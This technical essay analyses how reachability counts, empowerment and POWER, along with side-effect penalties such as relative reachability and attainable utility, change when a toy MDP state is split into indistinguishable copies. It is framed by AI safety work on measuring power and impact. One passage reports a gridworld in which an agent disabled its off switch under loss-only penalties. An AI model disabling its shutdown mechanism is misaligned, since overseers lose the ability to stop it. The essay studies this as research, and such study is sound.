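# Splitting a state into indistinguishable copies: a test of reachability, empowerment and average optimal value

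## What are the three measures, and what does it mean to split a state?

Reachable-state counts, empowerment and average optimal value are three formal measures of how much control an agent has over its future. The reachable-state count is the number of different states the agent can still reach. Empowerment comes from information theory and measures, in bits, how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Average optimal value is how well the agent could do, on average, if its goal were drawn at random, and its normalised form is called POWER.

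Researchers have wanted such measures for different purposes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses reachability to penalise a machine for unnecessary damage. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv) proposes its measure as a general-purpose drive that could guide an animal or a robot towards some situations over others when it has no particular task. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER to prove that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The newest comparison, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), sets empowerment beside a measure of goal attainment. It is motivated by AI safety, since a good measure would show when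 an AI system is amassing power and when people are losing it.

All three measures are calculated on a model of the world, and whoever writes the model has to decide where one state ends and the next begins. Splitting a state means replacing it in the model with several copies that nobody could ever tell apart. This makes the list of states longer without changing the world, so one would expect a measure of control to keep the same value. Some scores change anyway, depending on whether the agent or chance picks the copy, what empowerment takes as its output, and whether a separate reward is drawn for each copy. The definitions therefore have to be exact before any state is split.

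### The model and the example world

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that takes one action at each time step. It consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Turner and colleagues use finite sets of states and actions and write the probabilities as a transition function T. They leave out rewards at first because they want to vary them.

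A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function R gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each time step it spends there. Krakovna and colleagues, among others, instead attach rewards to pairs of a state and an action. This difference will matter when we add states. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The optimal value V∗(s) is the largest expected discounted total that any policy can collect starting from s. A terminal state is one the agent can't leave, so it keeps collecting that state's reward forever.

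An observation is what an observer's sensors report about the current state, and several states may give the same observation. In many MDPs, the agent sees the whole state, so there is no need to distinguish the two. Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective* describes how this happens in practice. An agent's designers choose an encoding, such as camera images or game screens, as the interface between the agent and its surroundings. If the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action, the observation can serve as the state. Otherwise, the state and the observation are different.

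Whether two actions have the same result depends on what one observes. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if one considers only which page is visible at the end, but different if one includes everything the reader sees and feels along the way. Anyone who defines a model's states, or computes a score from them, has to decide which differences count.

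The example world has six states, and all transitions are deterministic. The agent starts in S and can go left into room L or right into room H, but it cannot return from either. L has k buttons, where k is at least 2, and they all lead to the terminal state D, in which the agent is off. H also has buttons, some leading to the terminal state B and the rest to the terminal state C. At first, all six states look different, so each observation identifies exactly one state.

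Strictly, an MDP offers the same list of actions in every state, so a room with fewer distinct actions than the list contains has duplicates, which are harmless. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state when they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The k buttons in L are all equivalent in this sense.

### The three measures and the starting scores

The reachable-state count of a state s is the number of states the agent can reach from s. A state y is reachable if some policy gives the agent, starting from s, a positive probability of being in y at a later step. The state s itself is counted only if the agent can be there again, so a terminal state is included in its own count, but a room with no way back is not. The count is used to show how much of the world the agent can still reach, and so how much an irreversible action has closed off.

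Krakovna and colleagues use a graded version of the same idea. They define the reachability of y from x as the highest expected value, over all policies, of a discount factor raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. With the factor set to 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and reachability is the highest probability with which the agent ever arrives. The count also ignores the size of that probability and includes every state for which it is above zero. In the example world every probability is 0 or 1, so the count still captures them exactly. From L the agent can reach D, a count of 1. From H it can reach B and C, a count of 2. From S it can reach every state except S, a count of 5.

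Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" an action, its sensors "receive" an observation some time later, and the score is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the later observation can carry about the action:

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

Here A is the action, O is the later observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) from which the agent might pick its action in s. The mutual information I(A; O) is the entropy of O minus the entropy of O once A is known. Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, in bits, so the difference is how much learning the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. Empowerment is meant for finding situations in which an agent can make a difference that it can also perceive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early literature, liken it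 to a combination of two ideas from control theory: controllability, or influence on the world, and observability, or the ability to sense that influence.

Empowerment takes the maximum over p(a) because it measures what the agent could do rather than what it is likely to do. Suppose H has four buttons, one leading to B and three to C. An agent that pressed each button equally often would end in B a quarter of the time, and the observation would carry only 0.81 bits. Pressing the B button half the time raises that to 1 bit, and no distribution does better. The number of duplicate buttons therefore doesn't affect empowerment.

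In a world without chance, the action determines the observation, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the observation. This is largest when all the available observations are equally likely, which makes empowerment log₂ of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. From L it can bring about only "off", so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. From H it can bring about two observations, so its empowerment is 1 bit. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, explains the measure with almost the same two cases. In the first, an agent has a hundred actions but always perceives the same result, so it has no control over the world, as in room L with k = 100. In the second, an agent can reliably force the world into two states it can distinguish, so it has two futures to choose from, as in room H.

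The choice of what to include in O can change the score a good deal. In an experiment in the same paper, an agent on an infinite square grid can step in four directions or stay put. After five steps it can be in any of 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then add a box that the agent pushes when it walks into it. If the sensor measures both the agent's position and the box's, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce more combinations of the two positions. Empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere if the sensor measures only the agent's position, the same as without the box.

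We need two versions of empowerment. Sensor empowerment takes observations as the output, as in the formula above, while raw-state empowerment takes the model's state labels. Both appear in the literature. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines the output as a sensor applied to the state. The sensor may ignore some of the state's components, and the full-state version is the special case in which it passes everything through. In the example world before any splitting, every state has its own observation, so the two versions are equal.

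Empowerment also depends on the number of steps and on what counts as the output. Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment by letting A be a sequence of n actions and O the observation at the end of it. Turner and colleagues object that n is arbitrary, and they construct a world in which the score differs between even and odd n and never converges. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the agent react to what it sees along the way and take the whole trajectory as the output, which in deterministic worlds like theirs gives log₂ of the number of distinguishable trajectories. These choices don't affect L or H, where a single press decides everything that follows. The number of steps does matter for S. One step leads to L or H, which gives 1 bit, and two steps lead to D, B or C, which gives log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The endpoint and trajectory versions give the same two-step figure because only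 one path leads to each end.

POWER starts from the thought that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP a goal is a reward function, and V∗(s) is how well the agent can do at that goal from s. Averaging V∗(s) over many reward functions gives the average optimal value. As a measure of control this has two faults, which Turner and colleagues point out. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no say, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER repairs both:

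POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

The expectation E is over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts the present state's reward and rescales the rest, so the result is on the scale of a typical reward per step. We can use it to compare states by how well an agent could do from them when nobody knows which goal it will have.

Throughout, each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution on 0 to 1. The choice of distribution affects which states have high POWER. A distribution concentrated on the single reward function that gives reward only in D would give D the highest POWER of any state, as Turner and colleagues note for the terminal state in their example.

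From L the agent has no real choice. It collects R(L) once and then R(D) forever, so V∗(L) − R(L) = γR(D)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER leaves R(D), which is drawn uniformly with mean 1/2, so POWER(L) = 1/2 for any γ. At γ = 0.9, for example, the average optimal value of L is 5. Subtracting L's average reward of 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5. At γ = 0.99 the average optimal value rises to 50, but POWER is still 0.5.

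From H the agent goes to whichever of B and C has the higher reward, and the same cancellation leaves the mean of the larger of two draws. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger one has mean 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and POWER(H) = 2/3, again for every γ. S is a little more complicated because the rooms have rewards too. Going left is worth (1 − γ)R(L) + γR(D), going right is worth (1 − γ)R(H) + γ times the larger of R(B) and R(C), and POWER(S) is the mean of the better of these. As γ approaches 1, the weight on the rooms' rewards goes to 0 and the agent picks the best of three terminal states, so POWER(S) approaches 3/4.

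| State | Reachable states | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| H | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| S | 5 | 1 bit over one step, 1.58 bits over two | approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1 |

All three measures put H above L, which is surely right. The buttons in L give the agent nothing to decide.

### When two states are true copies

Splitting D tests the measures only if the new states are copies, meaning that every observer gets the same observations from each of them and each leads to the same future. They then differ only in their labels in the model.

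"The same future" cannot mean the same next label. An agent in copy D₁ stays in D₁, and an agent in copy D₂ stays in D₂. What has to match is where each action leads once one stops telling copies apart. Gather the states into groups, with each set of copies forming one group and every other state standing alone. Then for every action a and every group G,

the probability of moving from D₁ into G under a = the probability of moving from D₂ into G under a

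This condition is familiar in computer science as part of the definition of bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains, any given action in two bisimilar states earns the same immediate reward and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Bisimulation builds on lumpability, an older idea about when one can merge the states of a random process and still have a Markov process. Splitting is the reverse of lumping, so merging the copies of D restores the old model exactly.

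To be indistinguishable, two states must match in their future observations as well as their current one. Suppose a lamp stays on at the first press of a switch and goes off at the second. The lamp must have two different "on" states, because one is two presses from off and the other is one press away. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) deals with such cases by comparing traces, which are alternating sequences of observations and actions, and shows that a model with only one state cannot produce a trace of this kind. Castro and Panangaden's *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* adds probabilities. It treats two states as trace equivalent if, for every sequence of actions, they generate the same probabilities over sequences of observations. It finds that how trace equivalence relates to bisimulation depends on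 how much of the state is observable and in what way. The two notions agree for a terminal state like D, because every later observation is the same as the current one.

Bisimulation requires rewards to match, but the conditions for true copies do not. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats rewards as a further observable that should match when the process has them. The conditions for true copies can't include rewards, because POWER averages over reward functions that are introduced only after the model is complete. If the rewards for D₁ and D₂ are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the probability that they are equal is zero, so almost every reward function in the average gives the two states different rewards. They can still be copies only if a reward is a way of scoring outcomes rather than a signal the agent senses, because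 the agent could use such a signal to tell which copy it was in.

Observers include the agent and anyone or anything else that could take a reading, such as a bystander, an engineer with a meter, a camera, or somebody who arrives ten years later. They may also combine their readings. Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, depends only on the agent's own perceptions. They mention a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, though the patient never perceives it, directly or indirectly. This control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. But the neurosurgeon counts as an observer when testing for copies, so the brain with the neuron firing and the brain with it silent are different states, even if they feel the same to the patient. Likewise, the positions of the unseen box on the grid are not copies of one another, since anyone standing nearby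 could see where the box is.

The label "D₃" belongs to the description, not the example world, so a modeller who reads it off a page is not an observer in this sense. But if that world ran as a computer program that stored "D₃" in memory, an engineer could read the memory and tell D₃ from D₂, so the two states would not be copies. Turner quotes an objector who imagines a student who writes about every action in a blog with no readers, and a modeller who includes the blog in the state. These states are not copies either, because the posts differ and somebody could read them. Turner himself holds that an agent's encodings and the dynamics of its task determine the MDP, so the suggestion that "off" is secretly a million different states is a factual claim that could be false.

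If the modeller has split D so that button 3 leads to D₃, an observer who watches the agent press button 3 in L can work out the label. The copies are still indistinguishable, because the observer relies on seeing the press, which was just as visible when D was a single state, and the label allows no prediction that the press did not already allow. The conditions do exclude a trace of the press that persists in the world. If button 3 stayed lit afterwards, the states "off with button 3 lit" and "off with button 2 lit" would look different, and a model that used D for both would have been too coarse from the start. So the buttons in L spring back and leave no mark, and an agent that is off has no memory of what it did. The memory matters because Klyubin and colleagues allow the output of empowerment to include what the agent remembers, and an agent that remembered its last press would have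 log₂ k bits of empowerment in L without any splitting.

Copies that differ slightly, or that come apart only after a while, fail these conditions and are a separate problem.

### Four ways to split

In the chosen split, the modeller replaces D with k copies, D₁ to Dₖ. From L, the agent now enters D₁ by pressing button 1, D₂ by pressing button 2, and so on up to Dₖ. Every copy is terminal and gives the observation "off".

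The split changes nothing in the room. L has the same k buttons, wired the same way. The agent still goes off whichever one it presses, and an observer would see no difference from before. Only the labels at the ends of the arrows are new. In the formal model, though, the new labels make a real difference. The k buttons were equivalent actions in Turner and colleagues' sense, because they all led to D, and now no two of them are equivalent. The agent could not influence where it ended up before the split, but in the model it now has k different destinations.

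The random split also replaces D with D₁ to Dₖ, but the agent enters a copy at random. Every button leads to each copy with probability 1/k, so the buttons remain equivalent. To anyone in the world, the random split, the chosen split and no split all look the same, because in each case the agent presses a button and is then off. Comparing the two splits shows whether a score responds to the larger number of states or to the agent's apparent control over which copy it enters.

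With unreachable copies, the buttons still lead to D. The modeller adds k − 1 further copies to the list of states, each of which would look and behave like D if the agent were ever there, but no action in any state leads to them. The list has 5 + k states, as in the chosen and random splits. This case is worth checking because some measures average over the whole list. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, for example, is the average loss of reachability across all states in the model, so it divides by the length of the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that one of the axioms behind the goal-attainment measure they study rules out such effects by requiring that adding unreachable goals leave the score unchanged.

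The remaining case is to split a state that the agent only passes through, which in the example world is L or H. To split L, the modeller replaces it with copies L₁ to Lₖ, each with the same k buttons leading to the same single D. Either chance or the agent can pick the copy. If the agent picks, S needs k ways of going left that are duplicates before the split and lead to different copies after it. Every copy has one reachable state, 0 bits and POWER 1/2, just as L had, so any change in the scores has to appear one step earlier, at S.

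This case is separate from a split of D because the agent spends only one step in a copy of L and the rest of time in D. In the formula for going left from S, the room's reward has weight 1 − γ and the terminal state's has weight γ, so at γ = 0.99 the room accounts for 1% of the total weight and D for 99%. The reachable-state count gives every state the same weight, regardless of how long the agent stays there.

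## What happens to counts of reachable states?

A chosen split of D raises the reachable-state count of L from 1 to k. A random split does the same, because every button has some chance of leading to every copy and the count doesn't depend on how large that chance is. Adding unreachable copies leaves the count at 1.

The count from H stays at 2, so the counts from L and H are equal at k = 2, and L has the higher count from k = 3 on. At k = 9, the count is 9 from L and 2 from H. The count from S rises from 5 to 4 + k under either split. It rises by the same amount if the modeller splits L instead of D, although the agent spends only one step in L.

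A random split raises the count of reachable states as much as a chosen split does, but the increase is harder to defend. With a chosen split, the agent at least decides in the model which label comes next, whereas a random split doesn't give it that choice even in the model.

### Grading by probability

An obvious repair is to count a state for less when the agent is less likely to get there, as the graded reachability of Krakovna and colleagues does. In symbols, it is

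R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_rᴺ]

Here γ_r is the discount factor and N is the number of steps from x to y. The term is zero if the agent never reaches y. A state reaches itself in zero steps, so R(y; y) = 1 even for a room the agent can't return to after leaving, which the plain count leaves out.

With γ_r = 1, a state's score depends only on the probability of reaching it. From L, each copy in a chosen split scores 1, so the k copies together score k. In a random split, each copy scores 1/k, so together they score 1, the same as D alone. Grading therefore prevents a random split from raising the total, but not a chosen split. The formula uses the best policy for each target separately, so the sum includes all k copies even though the agent can only ever enter one. This is reasonable for a measure of options if the options differ.

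The fix also depends on the copies being terminal. Suppose each copy of D sent the agent back to L after one step. The agent could then keep pressing until it reached the copy it wanted, so without discounting every copy would score 1 and the sum would again be k. Discounting reduces the sum but does not remove the inflation. At γ_r = 0.9 and k = 9, each copy would score about 0.36, for a total of about 3.2, compared with 0.9 for D before the split.

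A learned version of the measure may score a random split the same as a chosen one. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimate reachability from the transitions the agent has already made, using a shortest-path rule that assumes a deterministic world. Once the agent had gone from L to each copy at least once, this rule would count every copy as fully reachable, as if the agent could choose which copy to reach.

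### Dividing by the number of states

Graded reachability was a step towards a penalty for side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. The agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, where the designer sets β. The penalty compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing.

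One simple penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. In the example world, both rooms get the full penalty of 1, before and after every split, because the agent can't get back to S from either. Splitting doesn't change this penalty only because the penalty doesn't measure how much the agent has lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one of their gridworlds, where the agent has to push a box out of its way and can't restore the starting position, an agent with this penalty pushes the box into a corner and leaves it stuck there.

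Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the lost reachability over all states. For a present state x, a baseline b and a model with n states, it is

d(x; b) = (1/n) · Σ over y of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

Because of the maximum with 0, gains in reachability don't offset losses. With this penalty, the agent takes a slightly longer path and leaves the box where the agent can still move it. The penalty uses the number of states to measure how serious a loss is, which solves the vase problem but makes the penalty depend on how finely the modeller has divided the world.

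The example world has no do-nothing action, so let the baseline be S, as if the agent had stayed put, and let γ_r = 1. All six states are reachable from S, including S itself. An agent that goes left keeps L and D and loses S, H, B and C, for a penalty of 4/6. An agent that goes right, to the room with the real choice, keeps H, B and C and loses S, L and D, for a lower penalty of 3/6.

If we choose to split D, the off state, into k indistinguishable copies, going left loses 4/(5 + k) of the reachable states and going right loses (2 + k)/(5 + k). Going left still loses the same four states from a larger total, while going right now loses all k copies of D and two other states.

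| Model | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| Chosen split of D, k = 2 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Chosen split of D, k = 9 | 4/14 | 11/14 |
| Random split of D, k = 9 | 4/14 | 3/14 |
| Unreachable copies of D, k = 9 | 4/14 | 3/14 |
| Chosen split of L, k = 9 | 12/14 | 11/14 |

The two penalties are equal at k = 2. At k = 9 the penalty strongly favours shutdown, though an observer couldn't distinguish this world from the one with six states. Under the random split, going right loses nine copies, each of which was reachable with probability 1/9, so together they count as the one state lost before the split. Unreachable copies add nothing to either sum. In both cases the order stays the same and only the denominator changes.

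The change of denominator can still affect what the agent does. Suppose β = 6 and going left earns 0.5 more task reward than going right. Before the split, the penalty for going left is larger by 6 × 1/6 = 1, so the agent goes right. With fourteen states, it is larger by only 6 × 1/14, about 0.43, so the agent goes left. A designer can undo this by raising β, and Krakovna and colleagues tune β separately for each environment. But no positive β corrects for the chosen split of D, because the wrong room then gets the larger penalty.

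If L is split into nine copies instead, an agent that goes left enters one copy and can no longer reach the other eight, while an agent that goes right can no longer reach any of the nine. Both actions make more states unreachable than before the split, and going left still makes one more unreachable than going right.

These figures are for the first move. Suppose the agent then presses a button, and the baseline for this second move is staying in the room. Before the split, the penalty for the press is 1/6 in L and 2/6 in H, so each route has a total penalty of 5/6. After the chosen split of D with k = 9, the penalty for the press is 9/14 in L and 2/14 in H, and each route's total is 13/14. Going left therefore postpones some of the penalty without reducing the total. An agent that discounts later penalties still prefers to go left, but at γ = 0.99 the advantage over the two moves is only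 0.005. It would be much larger if the agent could stay in a room for longer while the penalty was still calculated by comparing its position with S.

The second move also shows that a random split can increase the penalty. When the agent lands in D₃, for example, it loses its 1/9 chance of reaching each of the other eight copies. The formula counts those losses but ignores the gain in D₃, so the penalty for the press is about 1.9/14 instead of 1/14, even though it makes no difference which copy the agent lands in.

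### Rewards and future tasks in place of states

Turner's attainable utility penalty uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of the reachability of states. It averages how much an action changes the best value the agent could obtain under each function, counting gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues show that it generalises relative reachability, which is the case where each state has its own reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect the reward only once. This version has the same problem, because splitting D into nine copies adds eight reward functions that all reward the agent for being off.

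Whether a penalty counts gains as well as losses can affect whether an agent disables its off switch. In another of their gridworlds, the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. When the penalties compared the current state with the one that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of both penalties that count only losses, but not under the versions that count all changes. Counting gains doesn't help with splitting, however. Without discounting, the first move in the example world brings no gains, so the penalties in the table are the same either way.

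In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach some goal state. The goal is drawn uniformly from the model's n states, so each has probability 1/n.

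In the example world, one in six future tasks is to be off. After a chosen split with k = 9, nine in fourteen are. At γ = 0.99, the average value of a future task is about 0.33 from L and 0.50 from H before the split, and about 0.71 from L and 0.21 from H after it. The full method adds a baseline policy, so that the agent gets no reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. This doesn't remove the weighting, because in deterministic worlds the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues show.

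Sampling doesn't remove the effect of splitting a state either. In the version for larger environments, the agent draws its goals from a stored set of 100 states it has encountered. This excludes copies it can never enter, but copies it does enter are stored separately if the program gives them separate labels. The paper leaves a better choice of task distribution to later work and suggests learning one from human feedback.

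### Which states should count?

Turner objected to relative reachability on roughly these grounds, arguing that the penalty needs a sensible way to represent the state of the world and to weigh differences between states, and that neither may have a simple solution. Turner holds that attainable utility avoids the problem outside toy models, because its auxiliary rewards can apply directly to the agent's observations and actions. This is correct for copies, because if every auxiliary reward depends only on what the agent observes and does, each one gives all nine copies of D the same reward, and no split changes the penalty.

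Krakovna answered that both penalties depend on the representation and can be made safe in the same way. A reward for having a vase in the room is unaffected if the modeller starts distinguishing green vases from blue ones. But a reward function drawn at random over the finer list of states may assign the two colours different rewards, and then attainable utility changes too. Relative reachability can use the reachability of sets of states, such as "any state with a vase", instead of single states.

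This works in the example world if "any copy of D" is a single target. An agent in L then reaches it with probability 1 under both the chosen and the random split, and going left again loses 4/6 of the targets and going right 3/6. But the modeller has to pick the sets. If every non-empty set of states had equal weight, going left would lose about 24% of the sets before the split and going right 11%. After a chosen split with k = 9, going left would lose 0.1% and going right 12.5%, so the order would flip as before.

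In a later interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna proposed that the representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to human preferences. It should distinguish a red vase from a green one if people care about the color, but leave out the exact positions of the vase's molecules. Krakovna hoped that an agent trained on human tasks would learn suitable features by itself, but had not tried to build one.

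The rule merges the copies of D, since nobody could care which one the agent is in. It may also merge states that anyone can tell apart, such as B and C if people happen to be indifferent between them. If B and C merge, the model has five states, both rooms have a penalty of 3/5, and H loses its advantage. Krakovna accepts something like this consequence, doubting that a useful measure of impact can be independent of what people value. Merging states this way considerably changes a measure of control, because the score now depends on which of the agent's effects other people care about.

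The other remedy, suggested by Krakovna and colleagues, is to give each state its own weight in the sum, learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states more than others. In the example world, let each original state have weight 1/6 and let the nine copies share D's weight, so that each has 1/54. Under the chosen split, the penalties are then 4/6 and 3/6, as they should be. Under the random split, the same weights make the penalty for going right too small. Losing D should add 1/6, but each of the nine copies has weight 1/54 and was reachable only with probability 1/9, so losing them all adds only 1/54. The penalty falls from 0.50 to about 0.35. Merging the copies before calculating reachability works for both splits, so it is a better remedy than reweighting them afterwards. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna likewise thought that a good representation might make weights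 unnecessary.

### Counting and averaging in recent work

These penalties date from 2018 to 2020, but researchers still use their main components. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) penalises an agent by the average loss an action causes across several value functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes attainable utility with a finite set of auxiliary rewards that the designer supplies. In both cases, the penalty stays the same after any split if the functions come from a fixed list that treats all the copies alike, but not if the list has one entry per state. The second paper names three limitations of the original method: the computation it requires, the choice of penalty strength and the lack of guarantees. It does not include the representation of states among them.

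Other researchers use the number or variety of states a person can reach as a proxy for that person's control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite two earlier projects on machine assistance that took this approach, one of which used the measure as a proxy for empowerment. Sets of reachable states also remain part of the theory of power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates Turner's theorems about how an agent's options relate to its power. The theorems compare sets of possible futures and allow the labels of the states in them to be swapped.

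*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes the most direct successor, a measure of human power that forms part of an objective for AI systems. For each possible goal, Heitzig and Potham calculate the discounted probability that a person would attain it if they tried, and raise this to a power ζ greater than 1. They then sum over all goals and take the logarithm to base 2. They describe the probability as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. This is the measure of goal attainment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with empowerment. The measure's axiom about unreachable goals rules out the dilution that occurs with relative reachability.

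The axiom doesn't rule out the effect of a chosen split. Heitzig and Potham recognise that their measure can be distorted when some goals are "individuated in much more variations than others", and they consider making every state a goal as one remedy. This stops a designer from choosing a convenient list of goals, but whoever writes the list of states then has the same influence. With their preferred ζ = 2 and negligible discounting, an agent in L scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit before the split, since it has already attained the goal of being in L and can attain D. An agent in H scores log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. After a chosen split with k = 9, the agent in L scores log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, while the score in H is unchanged.

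A random split now moves the score in the opposite direction. Each of the nine copies contributes (1/9)², for a total of 1/9, and L falls to about 0.15 bits. The exponent gives more weight to reliable attainment. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because a person whose outcome is a lottery over k goals then scores as far below zero as a person who can choose among them scores above it. They read the lottery as a case in which nature has all the power. That reading is sensible when the k outcomes differ, but here they differ only in their labels. Grading by probability alone would keep the copies' total contribution at 1, so the exponent introduces a sensitivity to random splits that graded reachability did not have. The paper lists the world model's level of granularity among the things that independent critics should examine.

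## What happens to empowerment?

No split changes sensor empowerment. The agent in L has k buttons but always ends up observing "off", so L scores 0 bits before and after the split, whether the agent or chance picks the copy. Klyubin and colleagues gave a similar example of an agent with no control, which has a hundred actions but perceives only one result.

This holds in every state, because sensor empowerment depends on the model only through p(o | a), the probability of each later observation given each action. Copies of a state give the same observations, now and later, so adding them doesn't change these probabilities. H keeps its 1 bit, and S keeps 1 bit over one step and 1.58 bits over two. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can treat action sequences that lead to the same probabilities of sensor readings as a single "meta-action". The buttons in L amount to one meta-action,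 so L has zero empowerment, because a channel with only one possible input carries no information.

Raw-state empowerment uses the model's state labels as the output instead. After a chosen split, button 3 leads to D₃ and button 4 to D₄, so the final label shows which button the agent pressed.

### Adding the copy's number

The label D₃ has two parts. The letter D stands for something an observer could notice, namely that the agent is off, while the number 3 exists only in the model. Call the number J. The information that the whole label carries about the button A is I(A; D, J), and a standard result called the chain rule divides it between the two parts:

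I(A; D, J) = I(A; D) + I(A; J | D)

Suppose someone doesn't know which button the agent pressed, and learns the letter first and then the number. I(A; D) is how much the letter reduces their uncertainty about the button, and I(A; J | D) is how much the number then reduces it further.

In L the letter is always D, so it gives no information about the button, and I(A; D) = 0. This is also the sensor empowerment of L, because the letter is equivalent to the observation "off". Anything raw-state empowerment adds in L must therefore come from the number.

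Under a random split, J takes each of its k values with probability 1/k, whichever button the agent presses. Knowing the button therefore leaves the uncertainty about J unchanged at log₂ k bits. Mutual information measures the reduction in uncertainty, so I(A; J | D) = 0 and L still scores 0 bits. At k = 9 the label has 3.17 bits of entropy, all of it from chance. Raw-state empowerment thus avoids one fault of the reachable-state count, which rises to 9 under the same split.

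Under a chosen split, the button determines J, so I(A; J | D) equals the entropy of J. This is 0 if the agent always presses button 1 and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, if the agent presses all the buttons equally often. Empowerment uses the distribution of presses that maximizes this information, so L's score is log₂ k, which is 1 bit at k = 2, 1.58 bits at k = 3 and 3.17 bits at k = 9.

H still scores 1 bit, so L equals it at k = 2 and exceeds it from k = 3, just as with the reachable-state count. The thresholds match because, in a deterministic world, raw-state empowerment is the logarithm of the number of labels the agent can bring about. Empowerment therefore grows more slowly than the count as copies are added, but it still grows without limit, and 1,024 copies would give an agent in L 10 bits.

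Most real cases of partial control would fall between the two splits. Suppose there are nine copies, and each button leads to its own copy half the time and otherwise to a random one of the other eight. Someone who knows which button was pressed still has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it worked and, half the time, another 3 bits about which of the other eight copies came up. The average is 2.5 bits, so L scores 3.17 − 2.5 = 0.67 bits, and H again scores higher.

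The table gives the raw-state scores at k = 9. The two-step figures use the label at the end of the second step.

| Model | L | H | S, one step | S, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Chosen split of D | 3.17 | 1 | 1 | 3.46 |
| Random split of D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Unreachable copies of D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Chosen split of L | 0 in each copy | 1 | 3.32 | 1.58 |
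| Random split of L | 0 in each copy | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |

A chosen split of L raises the one-step score of S, because the agent can now reach ten labels, nine for L and one for H. The increase disappears at two steps, when the agent has left L and the final label is D, B or C. The increase would remain if the output were the whole path, as in the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use. Nine paths would then go through L and two through H, for a score of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits.

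The chosen split of D also changes which behaviour achieves the maximum from S. To reach 3.46 bits, the agent has to make all eleven final labels equally likely, so it must go left nine times in eleven. Its observations then carry only 0.87 bits about what it did, compared with 1.58 bits if it headed for D, B and C equally often. An agent that explored this way would spend most of its time on differences that nobody can observe.

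Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) give an example with the same mathematics in *What Is Worth Representing?*, which studies agents that edit their own models of the world. The channel runs from edits to future models. If n edits produce n different models that all achieve the same goals, the capacity is log n when the output is the model and zero when the output is the list of goals it achieves. They therefore evaluate their agents on the list of goals, which excludes what they call "purely syntactic diversity".

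They also prove that switching to the list can never increase the capacity. The same argument applies to labels and observations. If the agent's action affects the observation only through the state, the observation can't contain more information about the action than the state does. Sensor empowerment is therefore never higher than raw-state empowerment in these models, and the modeller can make the gap as large as they like by choosing how to split D.

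### How the sensor dropped out

Klyubin and colleagues use S for the state of the sensor and R for the rest of the system. Much of the later work uses nearly the same formula for empowerment, but with S as the state of the world.

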